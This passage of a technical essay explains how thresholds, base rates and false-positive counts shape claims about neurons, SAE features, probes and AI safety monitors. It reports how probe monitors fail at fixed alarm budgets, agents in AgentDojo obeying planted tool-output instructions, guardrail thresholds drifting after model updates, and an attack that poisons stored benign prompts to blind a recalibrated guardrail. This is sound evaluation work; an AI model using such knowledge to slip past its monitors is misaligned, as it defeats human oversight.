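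Another design, BatchTopK, keeps only the largest activations in each batch of training texts, so whether a feature counts as active on one text can depend on the other texts in the batch. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) avoids this after training by replacing the batch rule with a fixed threshold, which was between 0.74 and 0.79 in its six SAEs. "Above zero" in such an SAE therefore means above about 0.75 on the original scale.

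Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, measured how these hidden cut-offs affect accuracy. They trained SAEs on artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features, which gave them an error-free reference standard. They matched each SAE feature to the closest true feature and counted any activation above zero as positive. As they raised the number of SAE features active per input from 15 to 45, sensitivity rose and PPV fell. No setting did well on both, and the best SAE design reached an F1 score of about 0.88. The artificial data were built to fit the assumptions behind SAEs, so features in real language models may well do worse.

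Some papers use a higher threshold. *ConceptGuard* (2025), which uses SAE features to recognise prompts written to get around a model's safety training, tries thresholds at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of each feature's activations, at the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and at the maximum. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) uses a threshold based on the mean.

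### Network Dissection and its two cut-offs

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wanted to count the concepts that image networks had learned to detect. They assembled images labelled for nearly 1,200 concepts (objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours), with most of the labels marked pixel by pixel, and tested every channel against every concept.

For each channel, they record the activation at every position in every image and set a threshold T that only 0.5% of these activations exceed:

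P(activation > T) = 0.005.

The channel's map is coarser than the image, so they enlarge it to the image's size by interpolation and mark every pixel where its value reaches the threshold T. For each concept, they then compute the intersection over union of the marked pixels and the pixels labelled with that concept across the whole collection. If the result is above 0.04, the channel counts as a detector for that concept. If several concepts pass, they assign the channel the one with the highest score.

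The first cut-off makes every channel active equally often, however common its concept is. Suppose a channel marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 12.5% of them. Even if every marked pixel belongs to the concept, the score is only 0.5/12.5 = 0.04, so a channel for anything that common can't pass. Now suppose the concept also covers 0.5% of the pixels. If a share s of the marked pixels is correct, the score is s/(2 − s), which reaches 0.04 when s is about 0.077. The channel can therefore qualify as a detector with a sensitivity and a PPV of under 8% each, measured in pixels. (Bau and colleagues score each concept only on images with labels of the same category, so the marked share may differ somewhat from 0.5%.)

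A channel that just passes in this example has a likelihood ratio of about 17, which is still far above chance, so the rule does find real associations between channels and concepts. But it is a poor guide to whether a channel detects most instances of a concept, or whether most of its detections are correct. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the 0.04 cut-off "surprisingly low" and objects that it comes without an explanation.

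Bau and colleagues defend the 0.04 cut-off by arguing that a different value changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. This is a fair defence of their main use for the method, which was to compare networks, but it doesn't support a statement about a single channel. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies both the 0.5% quantile and the 0.04 cut-off to networks that read chest X-rays, again with the argument that only the comparison between models matters.

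A unit can also detect a concept well despite a low overlap score. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) revised the method, raising the share of activations above the threshold to 1% and having a second network label the pixels. One channel of a scene classifier scored only 0.09 for airplanes. They then used that channel to classify whole ImageNet photographs, counting a photograph as positive if its highest activation exceeded 23.4. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 85.6%, which is a Youden's J of 0.71. A unit can also pass the overlap test but detect its concept poorly, as the bus channel that Gale and colleagues examined did.

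### The top images, the best J and a fixed false-alarm rate

Taking the 60 strongest images sets a threshold that depends on the size of the collection. Gale and colleagues used 721,536 photographs, so 60 images are the top 0.008%, and a larger collection would raise the threshold further. Taking only 60 images also limits sensitivity. The collection had 1,241 monarch butterflies, so even a perfect monarch detector would have a sensitivity of at most 60/1,241, or about 5%, at this threshold.

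Maximising Youden's J means trying every threshold and keeping the one with the highest J. J gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, whatever the base rate. For the invented unit, J is 0.75 at a threshold of 20 and also at zero. Lowering the threshold from 20 to zero gains 15 butterflies and adds 135 false alarms, but J stays the same because these are 15% of the photographs with butterflies and 15% of those without. Anyone who has to look through the positives will probably prefer the threshold of 20.

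A researcher can choose the threshold by fixing the false-positive rate at a level the user can tolerate. The researcher scores a set of inputs without the concept, sets the threshold at the activation that, say, 1% of them exceed, and then measures sensitivity. This suits safety monitoring, where each alarm may interrupt a user or take up a reviewer's time. Setting the threshold requires no positive examples, which is convenient for rare concepts, but it does require enough negative examples that resemble the inputs the monitor will process in use.

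### Why the best threshold looks too good

A researcher who picks the threshold that does best on a test set, and reports its sensitivity and specificity on the same test set, will tend to overstate how accurate it is on new data. Each threshold's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by chance, and picking the highest figure favours thresholds whose accuracy was overestimated.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the size of this effect. The PHQ-9 is a nine-item questionnaire, and a high total score suggests depression. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, 4,541 of whom had major depression, and treated the pool as a complete population. The cut-off with the highest J in the pool was a score of 8 or more, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of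 82.0%. They then drew simulated studies of four sizes from the pool, 1,000 of each size, and chose the best cut-off for each study from its own data.

| Participants per study | Sensitivity overstated by (percentage points) | Studies that picked the right cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 17% |
| 200 | 4.9 | |
| 500 | 2.2 | |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 33% |

The chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21 in simulated studies with 100 participants, and still ranged from 5 to 11 in those with 1,000. Specificity stayed within one percentage point of the true value on average, largely because most participants had no depression. But a study of 100 people includes only about ten with depression, so each of them changes the measured sensitivity by about ten points. When every simulated study used the cut-off of 8, fixed in advance, the average error in sensitivity was under one point at every sample size.

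Real studies of the questionnaire are closer to the small end of this range. The 100 studies in the pool had a median of 194 participants and 28 cases of depression. Researchers often conclude from such studies that their group of patients needs its own cut-off. Levis and colleagues show that cut-offs can differ between studies by chance, since all of their simulated studies came from one population.

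For a unit, the number of inputs that have the concept likewise matters most. A test set of thousands of texts may contain only ten that mention a rare concept, and a threshold tuned on those ten will make the unit look more accurate than it is. Tuning could also slightly overstate the accuracy of the invented butterfly unit, which has 100 positives. The easiest remedy is to choose the threshold on one half of the data and report accuracy on the other half.

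Researchers often choose a unit's concept from the data as well. Gale and colleagues searched over every threshold and every ImageNet category to find each unit's highest J. In 2020, Bau and colleagues computed overlap scores on images held out from training, but they used the same images to pick each unit's best match out of 1,825 concepts. With this many candidates, some weak matches will look good by luck, especially for concepts with few examples. Bau and colleagues' airplane test avoided this problem because it used a separate dataset, ImageNet.

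### A high AUROC with few detections

AUROC needs no threshold, but it doesn't avoid the problem. It averages sensitivity over every false-positive rate from 0 to 1, and someone who can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 5% will never use the other 95% of that range.

This leaves a lot of room. Let s be the sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 5%. Sensitivity can't be higher than s to the left of that point on the ROC curve, and it can't be higher than 1 to the right, so

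AUROC ≤ 0.05 × s + 0.95 × 1.

For an AUROC of 0.957, this gives s ≥ 0.14, so a monitor with this excellent score could detect anywhere from 14% to 100% of cases at a 5% false-positive rate. If the AUROC is 0.95 or lower, the sensitivity could be zero.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested where real monitors fall in this range. In the first of four settings, the monitors had to recognise high-stakes requests to a language model. Gao set each threshold on separate data to allow a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and then kept it fixed.

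| Monitor | AUROC | Sensitivity at the 5% budget | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the request | 0.940 | 38% | 0.3% |
| Probe on activations | 0.945 | 50% | 1.0% |
| Both combined | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% |

The three AUROCs lie within 0.02 of each other, while sensitivity ranges from 38% to 64%. Gao had only 69 negative examples for setting the threshold, so he chose a cautious one, and the monitors' false-alarm rates were at most a fifth of the 5% allowed (last column). At the full 5%, the most sensitive monitor would have caught more than 64% of positives. Caution reduced sensitivity less in the second setting, where a probe predicted whether a model would refuse a request. The probe had an AUROC of 0.934 and a sensitivity of 72%, which rose only to 75% without the safety margin.

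The third setting was AgentDojo, a test environment in which an AI agent reads tool output containing a planted instruction. The monitors used the agent's activations just afterwards to predict whether it would carry out the instruction. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. At the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. It also raised no false alarms, so nearly all scores were below the threshold. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and labels the result as based on too few, but missing all 38 is hard to explain by chance alone.

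A monitor's AUROC and its performance at the chosen threshold can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory analysis of the refusal task, Gao retrained the probe to concentrate on false-positive rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and the false-positive rate dropped from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt aimed at 5% lowered sensitivity from 72% to 57%, so the method does not reliably improve performance at the chosen threshold.

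### What counts as one false alarm

The AUROC of 0.92 is based on individual attempts, whereas the zero out of 38 is based on cases, each of which includes ten attempts by the agent at the same task. A false-positive rate calculated per attempt can differ severalfold from one calculated per case.

Suppose that a monitor checks an agent ten times during a harmless task, and that each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others. The chance that one check stays silent is 0.95. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

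1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401.

A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate per check interrupts 40% of harmless tasks if each task has ten independent checks, and 64% if each has twenty. Real checks on one task are rarely independent. With ten checks, the share of harmless tasks interrupted can range from 5%, if the checks always agree, to 50%, if their false alarms never coincide. Researchers can't work out this share from the per-check rate, however many checks they collect, so they have to count false alarms by task. Gao does this by taking the highest score within each case and setting the threshold on those maxima.

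SAE features have the same problem on a larger scale, because researchers usually record their activations token by token. If tokens were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per token would give at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, of 100-token passages without the concept. To support a claim that a feature detects a concept in passages, researchers need to measure the false-positive rate per passage.

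### How many negatives it takes to certify a limit

A threshold that gave 5% false alarms on a small sample may give many more in use. Gao therefore asks for 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%, which sets a minimum number of negative examples.

The safest threshold that a sample can supply is its highest negative score. Call the score that exactly 5% of all negatives exceed the true limit. The highest score in the sample is too low to be a safe threshold only if every negative in the sample happened to fall below the true limit. Each one does so with probability 0.95, so for m independent negatives the chance of this is 0.95ᵐ. To keep it at or below 5%,

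0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4.

When the threshold is the highest score among the negatives, it takes at least 59 independent negatives to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 5%. A limit of 10% takes 29, and a limit of 1% takes 299. Ten attempts at the same task count as one negative because they are not independent. Even with enough negatives, the threshold may miss most of the positives, since the highest negative score may be above most of the positive scores.

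In Gao's fourth setting, monitors predicted whether an agent working in a web browser would fail its task. Gao had 23 independent negatives for setting the threshold. The probe's AUROC was 0.874, but no threshold could meet either limit with the required confidence, so Gao reported none.

AgentDojo had enough negatives, 100 of them, but the thresholds chosen for a 10% limit still produced false alarms in 18.7% of test cases for the probe and 20.0% for the probe combined with text features. If the test cases had been like the earlier ones, the chance of a rate as high as the probe's would have been about 0.2%. The certificate is valid only if new negatives come from the same population as the old ones, and here they evidently didn't.

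### When the model changes and the threshold doesn't

Developers often update their models and may keep using a probe trained on an earlier version. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold so that 1% of benign prompts exceeded it. They then replaced the model with an updated version, keeping the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 tests.

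In ten of the tests the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. The AUROC never moved by more than 0.006. The two most extreme cases both involve versions of Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model:

| Update | AUROC | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model v0.1 to its instruction-tuned version | 0.917 → 0.911 | 1.0% → 15.1% | 40% → 79% |
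| Instruction-tuned v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | Fell by about 95% | 74% → 37% |

Checking only the AUROC would not have revealed the problem with either update. After the first update, the guardrail blocks 15 times as many harmless prompts as before. The second update is more dangerous, because the guardrail now misses most harmful prompts and the drop in false alarms may look like an improvement.

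AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same, but more prompts score above the old threshold. If the scores of benign prompts are normally distributed, a threshold that 1% of them exceed is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Raising all the scores by 1.3 standard deviations would increase that share to 15%. In the actual updates, both the mean and the spread of the scores changed, and together these changes accounted for most of the change in the false-positive rate.

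Eight of the nine tests in the first group showed a doubling, but only two of the nine in the second. Most updates in the first group turned a base model into a chat model, while most in the second were between chat models. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the comparison can't establish that updates between chat models are safer.

Resetting the threshold takes little work and no new labels. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored benign prompts with the updated model and set the new threshold so that 1% of them, or ten prompts, could score above it. This brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine tests of the first group. The method relies on the stored prompts being benign. If an attacker replaces ten of them with harmful prompts that score very high, those ten fill the 1%, and the new threshold ends up above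 every benign prompt. In a test of this attack, the guardrail flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### Whether a claim about a unit needs a threshold

There is a serious case against thresholds altogether. Turning an activation into a yes or no throws information away, as the likelihood ratio for each band of the invented unit's activations makes clear:

| Activation | Share of photographs with a butterfly | Share of photographs without | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a butterfly |
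|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50 | 0.40 | 0.006 | 72 | 89% |
| Above 20, up to 50 | 0.40 | 0.044 | 9 | 50% |
| Above 0, up to 20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.7% |

With a threshold of 20, activations of 25 and 90 both count as a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 16, which is too high for the first and much too low for the second. The network itself has no such threshold, since later layers receive the activation itself. A researcher who wants to know what information a layer contains may reasonably care only about whether the activations rank inputs correctly. Gao accepts this and requires only evidence of ranking on fresh data for the claim that a concept is accessible in a model's activations. The stronger claim that a monitor works as an alarm requires a locked threshold and a measured false-alarm rate.

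Saying that a unit detects butterflies is a stronger claim than saying that its activation correlates with them. It means that the unit gets individual photographs right, and checking that requires a threshold below which an activation counts as a miss. A researcher who prefers not to set a threshold can claim correlation instead. One who says "detects" needn't choose just one threshold. Levis and colleagues recommend that studies of the depression questionnaire publish accuracy at every threshold, and doing the same for a unit whose activations are already on file requires only a longer table.

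## How the base rate changes what a positive result means

Once a researcher has fixed a threshold, a unit has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate on a given kind of input. Someone who sees the unit become active wants to know how likely it is that the concept is present. That probability can't be calculated from these two rates alone, because it also depends on how common the concept is among the inputs, which is a property of the collection, not the unit.

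### From error rates to PPV

Take N inputs, a share π of which have the concept. A unit with sensitivity Se is above threshold on N·π·Se of them. It is also above threshold on N·(1 − π)·FPR of the inputs without the concept, where FPR is its false-positive rate. The PPV is the first count divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

PPV = π·Se / [π·Se + (1 − π)·FPR].

Suppose a unit has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, and a researcher runs it on a million inputs.

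| Base rate | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.009 |

Below a base rate of 1%, the number of false positives hardly changes as the base rate falls, because nearly all the inputs already lack the concept. The number of true positives falls in proportion to the base rate, so the PPV falls too. This unit's likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.01 = 90, so its PPV is above one half only if there are fewer than 90 inputs without the concept for each one with it.

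A positive result with a low PPV can still be informative. At a base rate of 0.1%, it raises the chance that the concept is present from one in 1,000 to about one in 12. A reviewer who checks only the 10,890 positives will find 900 of the 1,000 inputs with the concept and can skip 99% of the collection. Doctors use cheap screening tests this way, following a positive result with a more accurate test. But anyone who treats the unit's activity as proof that the concept is present will be wrong about 11 times out of 12.

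The formula assumes that sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes, but a collection with a different base rate often contains different kinds of cases too, so these rates may also change.

### The monarch butterfly neuron

Gale and colleagues provide the best worked case because they tested AlexNet's units on so many images. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They then recorded the activations of 5,210 units in three hidden layers and compared several measures of how selective each unit is for a category.

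The collection for neuron fc6.1199 contains 1,241 photographs of monarch butterflies and 720,295 others. The base rate is therefore 0.17%, or one monarch photograph for every 580 others.

| Threshold | Monarchs above | Others above | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 59 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00014% | 0.98 |
| Top 100 | 95 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.0007% | 0.95 |
| Best Youden's J (0.82) | At most 1,169 | At most 88,000 | At most 0.94 | At most 12% | As low as 0.013 |
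| Zero | 1,169 | 120,000 to 124,000 | 0.94 | 17% | 0.009 to 0.010 |

The top-100 figures come from an earlier conference paper on the same neuron, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019). The limits in the third row follow from the published J and the count of monarchs at zero. The neuron's activation is exactly zero on 72 of the 1,241 monarchs, so at any threshold of zero or higher it can detect at most 1,169 of them, a sensitivity of 0.94. Since J is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, a J of 0.82 means the false-positive rate is at most 0.12. The last row is a range because the paper's counts of activations at zero (596,734) and above zero (121,586) add up to 3,216 fewer than the total it gives.

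At the top-60 threshold, almost every positive is correct, but the neuron misses 95% of the monarchs. At the threshold with the best J, it detects most monarchs, but false positives may outnumber true positives 75 to one because the false-positive rate of 12% applies to 720,295 photographs. The same rate would be tolerable in a collection that was half monarchs.

### Two quantities called the false alarm rate

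"False alarm ratio" usually means one minus the PPV, and "false alarm rate" usually means the false-positive rate, but weather forecasters have long confused the two. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, tabulates a set of American tornado forecasts from 1884. Of 100 forecasts of a tornado, 72 were false alarms, so the false alarm ratio was 72%. There were 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so the false alarm rate was only 2.6%. *CORRIGENDUM* (2009), a notice in the journal *Weather and Forecasting*, corrects an earlier article that had written "rate" for "ratio".

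Gale and colleagues made the same kind of slip with neuron fc6.1199. Their methods define "false alarm rate" as the false-positive rate, but the rate of over 99% they report at the best J is one minus the PPV. Two other figures in the paper confirm the mix-up. The paper gives 0.96 as the lowest false alarm rate of any unit. If that were a false-positive rate, no unit could have a J above 0.04, yet the best unit has a J of 0.91. The paper also gives a false alarm rate of 0.02 at the top-60 threshold, which matches one minus the PPV (1/60). A false-positive rate of 0.02 would mean that about 14,400 other photographs passed the threshold, when only one did.

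The figure of "over 99%" is slightly too high even as one minus the PPV, the share of positives that are false. With at most 88,000 false positives and 1,169 true positives, that share is at most 98.7% for fc6.1199. It would be 98.1% if the sensitivity at that threshold was 0.90. The paper also gives over 99% for unit 3290, which has a J of 0.91. Its false-positive rate is therefore at most 0.09, or about 65,000 photographs, so the false share can't be above 98.1%. For fc6.1199 the share does exceed 99% if every activation above zero counts as positive, but J is then only about 0.77. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument, and the calculation may have used slightly different counts or thresholds from the printed ones.

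Peer review did not catch the problem. The manuscript that *Vision Research* accepted contains both the definition and the figure of over 99%, although one chart panel is labelled "False alarm proportion", which fits the calculation better.

### What remains of the case against object detectors

Suppose someone tested the same neuron, at the same threshold, on the 1,241 monarchs and 1,241 other photographs drawn at random. A false-positive rate of 12% would give about 151 false positives, so the PPV would be 1,169/(1,169 + 151), or 0.89. This is the lowest PPV consistent with a J of 0.82, compared with 0.013 on the full collection.

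The base rate affects the paper's main conclusion. Gale and colleagues end their published abstract by stating that image-classifying networks of this type "do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers". Their more relaxed standard for a detector requires more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. At the threshold that gives its best J, the monarch neuron fails the second condition on ImageNet but meets both on the balanced set. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so on average there are about 999 photographs from other categories for each one from the unit's own. A unit therefore needs a likelihood ratio of around 1,000 to get more hits than false alarms. This demanding standard results from the number of categories in the dataset and was not chosen as the right one for a detector.

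Because J ignores the base rate, the threshold with the best J is a poor choice for meeting the standard, and a stricter one might do better. To pass on ImageNet, the neuron would need a threshold with at least 621 monarchs above it and fewer other photographs than monarchs. Since the neuron can detect at most 1,169 monarchs, its false-positive rate at that threshold would have to be below about 0.16%. Any such threshold lies between the best J and the top 100, but the figures at those two points don't show whether one exists.

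Gale and colleagues also argue from the share of a category's images that rank above every image of any other category. For monarchs, the best unit in the three layers reached only 8%. But this measure also depends on the size of the collection, because a single unusual photograph among the 720,295 is enough to exclude every monarch ranked below it. A smaller collection would probably have given a higher figure.

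Several of the findings hold at any base rate. The monarch neuron's activation was zero for 72 monarch images that AlexNet still classified correctly, so it isn't a perfect detector, and the network can recognise a monarch without it. Under the rule that Zhou and colleagues proposed, a unit counts as a detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images show the concept, and some units that meet this rule miss nearly all examples of their concept. Some units that had been accepted as detectors fail even on their strongest images. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, the unit with the highest Network Dissection score for buses had no buses among its top 60 images. Rarity doesn't explain this, since buses fill three ImageNet categories, while monarchs fill only one and still made up 59 of the monarch neuron's top 60.

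Good evidence shows that these hidden units don't separate categories cleanly. Whether any of them should be called a detector depends on the collection it is meant to be used on.

### Tokens, passages and documents

The photograph is the obvious unit to count in image data, but text can be counted by token, passage or document, and each choice gives a different base rate for the same concept in the same text.

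Imagine 1,000 documents, each with ten passages of 100 tokens. Ten documents mention a certain bridge in two passages each, once per passage, and each mention takes up three tokens. A unit is active on 54 of these 60 tokens, including at least one in every passage that mentions the bridge. It is also active on one token in each of ten documents that never mention the bridge.

| Counted by | Base rate | True positives | False positives | False-positive rate | PPV |
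|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.006% | 54 | 10 | 0.001% | 0.84 |
| Passage | 0.2% | 20 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| Document | 1% | 10 | 10 | 1% | 0.50 |

The base rate rises from top to bottom, which by itself would raise the PPV, but the PPV falls because the false-positive rate rises faster. The true positives sit close together, so they merge as the units of counting get larger, while the false positives are scattered and stay separate. If all ten false activations had fallen in one document, the PPV by document would have been 10/11, or 0.91. We therefore can't infer how often a flagged document is a false alarm from a PPV measured on tokens, which may be too high or too low depending on how the activations cluster.

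SAE features are usually rare at the level of tokens. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each of a large number of SAE features, lists one feature that it describes as active on Arabic text, with an activation density of 0.007%. The density is the share of tokens on which a feature is active, whether rightly or wrongly:

density = π·Se + (1 − π)·FPR.

The denominator of the PPV is the unit's density, the fraction of tokens on which it activates, so the PPV can never exceed π/density, where π is the base rate. A density of 0.007% limits the false-positive rate to about 0.007% per token, but if only one token in 100,000 were Arabic, at least six out of every seven activations would be false.

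Anthropic's earlier Arabic-script feature, with its likelihood ratio of about 3,300, had a PPV of 81% in training data in which 0.13% of tokens were Arabic script. The same likelihood ratio would give a PPV of 30% in text with a tenth as much Arabic, and 99.97% on a balanced set of tokens.

### What a balanced probe set conceals

Researchers build probe sets that are half positive so that they have enough examples to measure sensitivity. If a concept occurs in one text in 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 texts will probably contain no examples of it. But the PPV measured on a half-positive set overstates the PPV on ordinary text, where the concept is much rarer.

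At a base rate of 50%, the formula reduces to Se/(Se + FPR), which is close to 1 for any unit with a reasonably low false-positive rate. For example, two units might both have a sensitivity of 0.90 but false-positive rates of 1% and 0.01%. On 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the first will raise about ten false alarms and the second most likely none, so their PPVs are 0.99 and 1.00, a difference few readers would care about. When only one input in 10,000 is positive, the PPVs are 0.009 and 0.47.

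A probe's scores also depend on the base rate in its training set. Probes are often fitted by logistic regression, which treats the score w · x + b as the logarithm of the odds that the concept is present. If the training set was balanced, those odds apply to a balanced collection. Adding log[π/(1 − π)] converts a well-calibrated score to a base rate of π. For a concept found in one input out of 10,000, this correction is −9.2. If the probe gives an input a 99% chance of having the concept, the odds are 99 to 1 at the training base rate but 99 to 9,999 at the real one, or a chance of about 1%.

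### How many negatives a rare concept needs

For rare concepts, the PPV depends mostly on the false-positive rate, and a small probe set can't measure a very low rate. The calculation behind Gao's 59 negatives for a limit of 5% also works for lower limits. If a unit is inactive on all n negatives in a probe set, a researcher can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A unit with no false positives on 1,000 negatives could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%. At that rate, with a base rate of one in 10,000 and a sensitivity of 0.90, its PPV would be 0.03.

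Rearranging the PPV formula gives the false-positive rate that a target requires:

FPR ≤ Se × π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

For a concept found in one input in 10,000, even a unit that never misses needs a false-positive rate of at most one in 10,000 to have a PPV of one half. Certifying this takes about 30,000 negatives without a single false positive. A sensitivity of 0.90 raises the number slightly:

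| Base rate | Clean negatives for a PPV of 0.5 | Clean negatives for a PPV of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 330 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,300 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 33,000 | 300,000 |

One false positive raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the researcher would then need over half as many negatives again.

The texts used as negatives must also actually lack the concept. Among 30,000 texts drawn at random, about three will contain a concept that occurs once in 10,000. If the researcher assumes that all the texts are negative, a good unit will be active on those three, and its correct detections will be counted as false positives. Checking the texts that the unit flags corrects this, and takes little work because there are few of them. A simpler design is to run the unit over a very large random sample and label only the positives. As with partial verification in medicine, this does not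 measure sensitivity, but it measures the PPV directly at the base rate of the sample. A unit with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 100 positives from 530,000 texts. Labelling 100 texts takes an afternoon, and running the unit requires only computing time.

Counting tokens as independent cases can make a sample seem much larger than it is. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent cases if the claim is about new people. Tokens from the same passage aren't independent either. Neuronpedia's page for a feature in Google's Gemma 2 model draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 3.1 million tokens. If none of the prompts contained the concept and the feature never activated, treating the tokens as independent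 would put the false-positive rate below about one in a million tokens. For a claim about passages, the sample size is 24,576 at most, and the limit is about one in 8,000. That limit would be slightly too high to show a PPV of at least one half for a concept found in one passage in 10,000.

By this measure, Gale and colleagues' collection, with 720,295 negatives, is one of the few large enough to examine a rare concept. Researchers using only a few hundred photographs of each kind would have found a fairly good monarch detector and could not have noticed the false alarms.

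### Restating published results at a chosen base rate

If a paper gives a unit's sensitivity and false-positive rate, a reader can put any base rate into the formula. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) does this for detectors meant to recognise when planted instructions have taken over an AI agent. These detectors use the record of the agent's actions, and most have no access to activations inside a network, but the arithmetic is the same. The study audited eleven earlier evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of their mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Successful attacks on a working system are presumably much rarer.

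The table applies the formula to the study's results for three detectors. The first is a logistic regression that uses data on which tools an agent called and how it used them. The other two use versions of AlignmentCheck, a published prompt with which a language model checks whether the agent's latest action serves the user's request.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV at 50% | PPV at 2% | PPV at 0.1% |
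|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.004 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.900 | 0.173 | 0.84 | 0.096 | 0.005 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.023 |

The logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.879, which many papers would report as a success. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would flag 203 sessions in every 1,000, and 188 of those would be harmless. The two versions of AlignmentCheck have almost the same sensitivity. What separates them at 2% is the false-positive rate, and on a balanced test set that difference would have raised the PPV only from 0.84 to 0.96. (The logistic regression ran on a different benchmark from the other two, so its row isn't a fair comparison with theirs.)

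The 2% base rate is an assumption. The true share of hijacked sessions is unknown, so Abbasi and colleagues use rates from 1% to 10%, with the lower limit determined by the size of their test set. They also found that the logistic regression's PPV at 2% could range from 0.039 to 0.117 depending on which harmless sessions were chosen, so a reader needs to know how those sessions were selected as well as the base rate.

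Discarding positives to give a test set the desired base rate loses evidence about sensitivity and has no advantage over using the formula. An earlier version of the study discarded positives, and its uncertainty interval for average precision, a related summary of the logistic regression's performance at a 2% base rate, was about two and a half times as wide.

Neither approach makes up for having too few negatives. One detector in the study, which read the full text of every step, flagged 76% of the attacks and none of the 825 harmless sessions, so its estimated PPV is 1.00 at every base rate. After allowing for the uncertainty from testing only 825 harmless sessions, Abbasi and colleagues can guarantee a PPV of only 0.77 at an attack rate of 2%. With the same allowance, the guaranteed PPV at an attack rate of 0.1% would be about 0.14.

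## Which summary measure to report

Restating a result at another base rate requires its sensitivity and false-positive rate. Interpretability papers more often give a single score, and the choice of score varies between papers. Oikarinen and colleagues collected 19 studies that score descriptions of units and found that most rely on one or two measures, usually without justifying the choice. They added some standard statistics that none of these studies had used, for a total of 18 measures, and then tested the measures.

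These studies are comparable despite their differences because each one pairs the unit's activation on every input with a label for whether the concept is present. A measure is a formula that computes a score from these pairs.

### Deleting labels and adding false ones

The paper's motivating example has six photographs, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the three pets. If researchers describe it as an animal detector, its PPV is 1, although it misses half of the animals. If they describe it as a dog detector, its sensitivity is 1, although one of its three positives is a cat. A description can therefore be too broad despite a perfect PPV, or too narrow despite perfect sensitivity. Intersection over union, counted here in photographs instead of pixels, is 1 for "pets", 0.67 for "dogs" and 0.5 for "animals".

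Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two general tests. Both start from a unit and its correct concept. The missing labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds false positive labels to randomly chosen inputs until they equal the true ones in number, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases.

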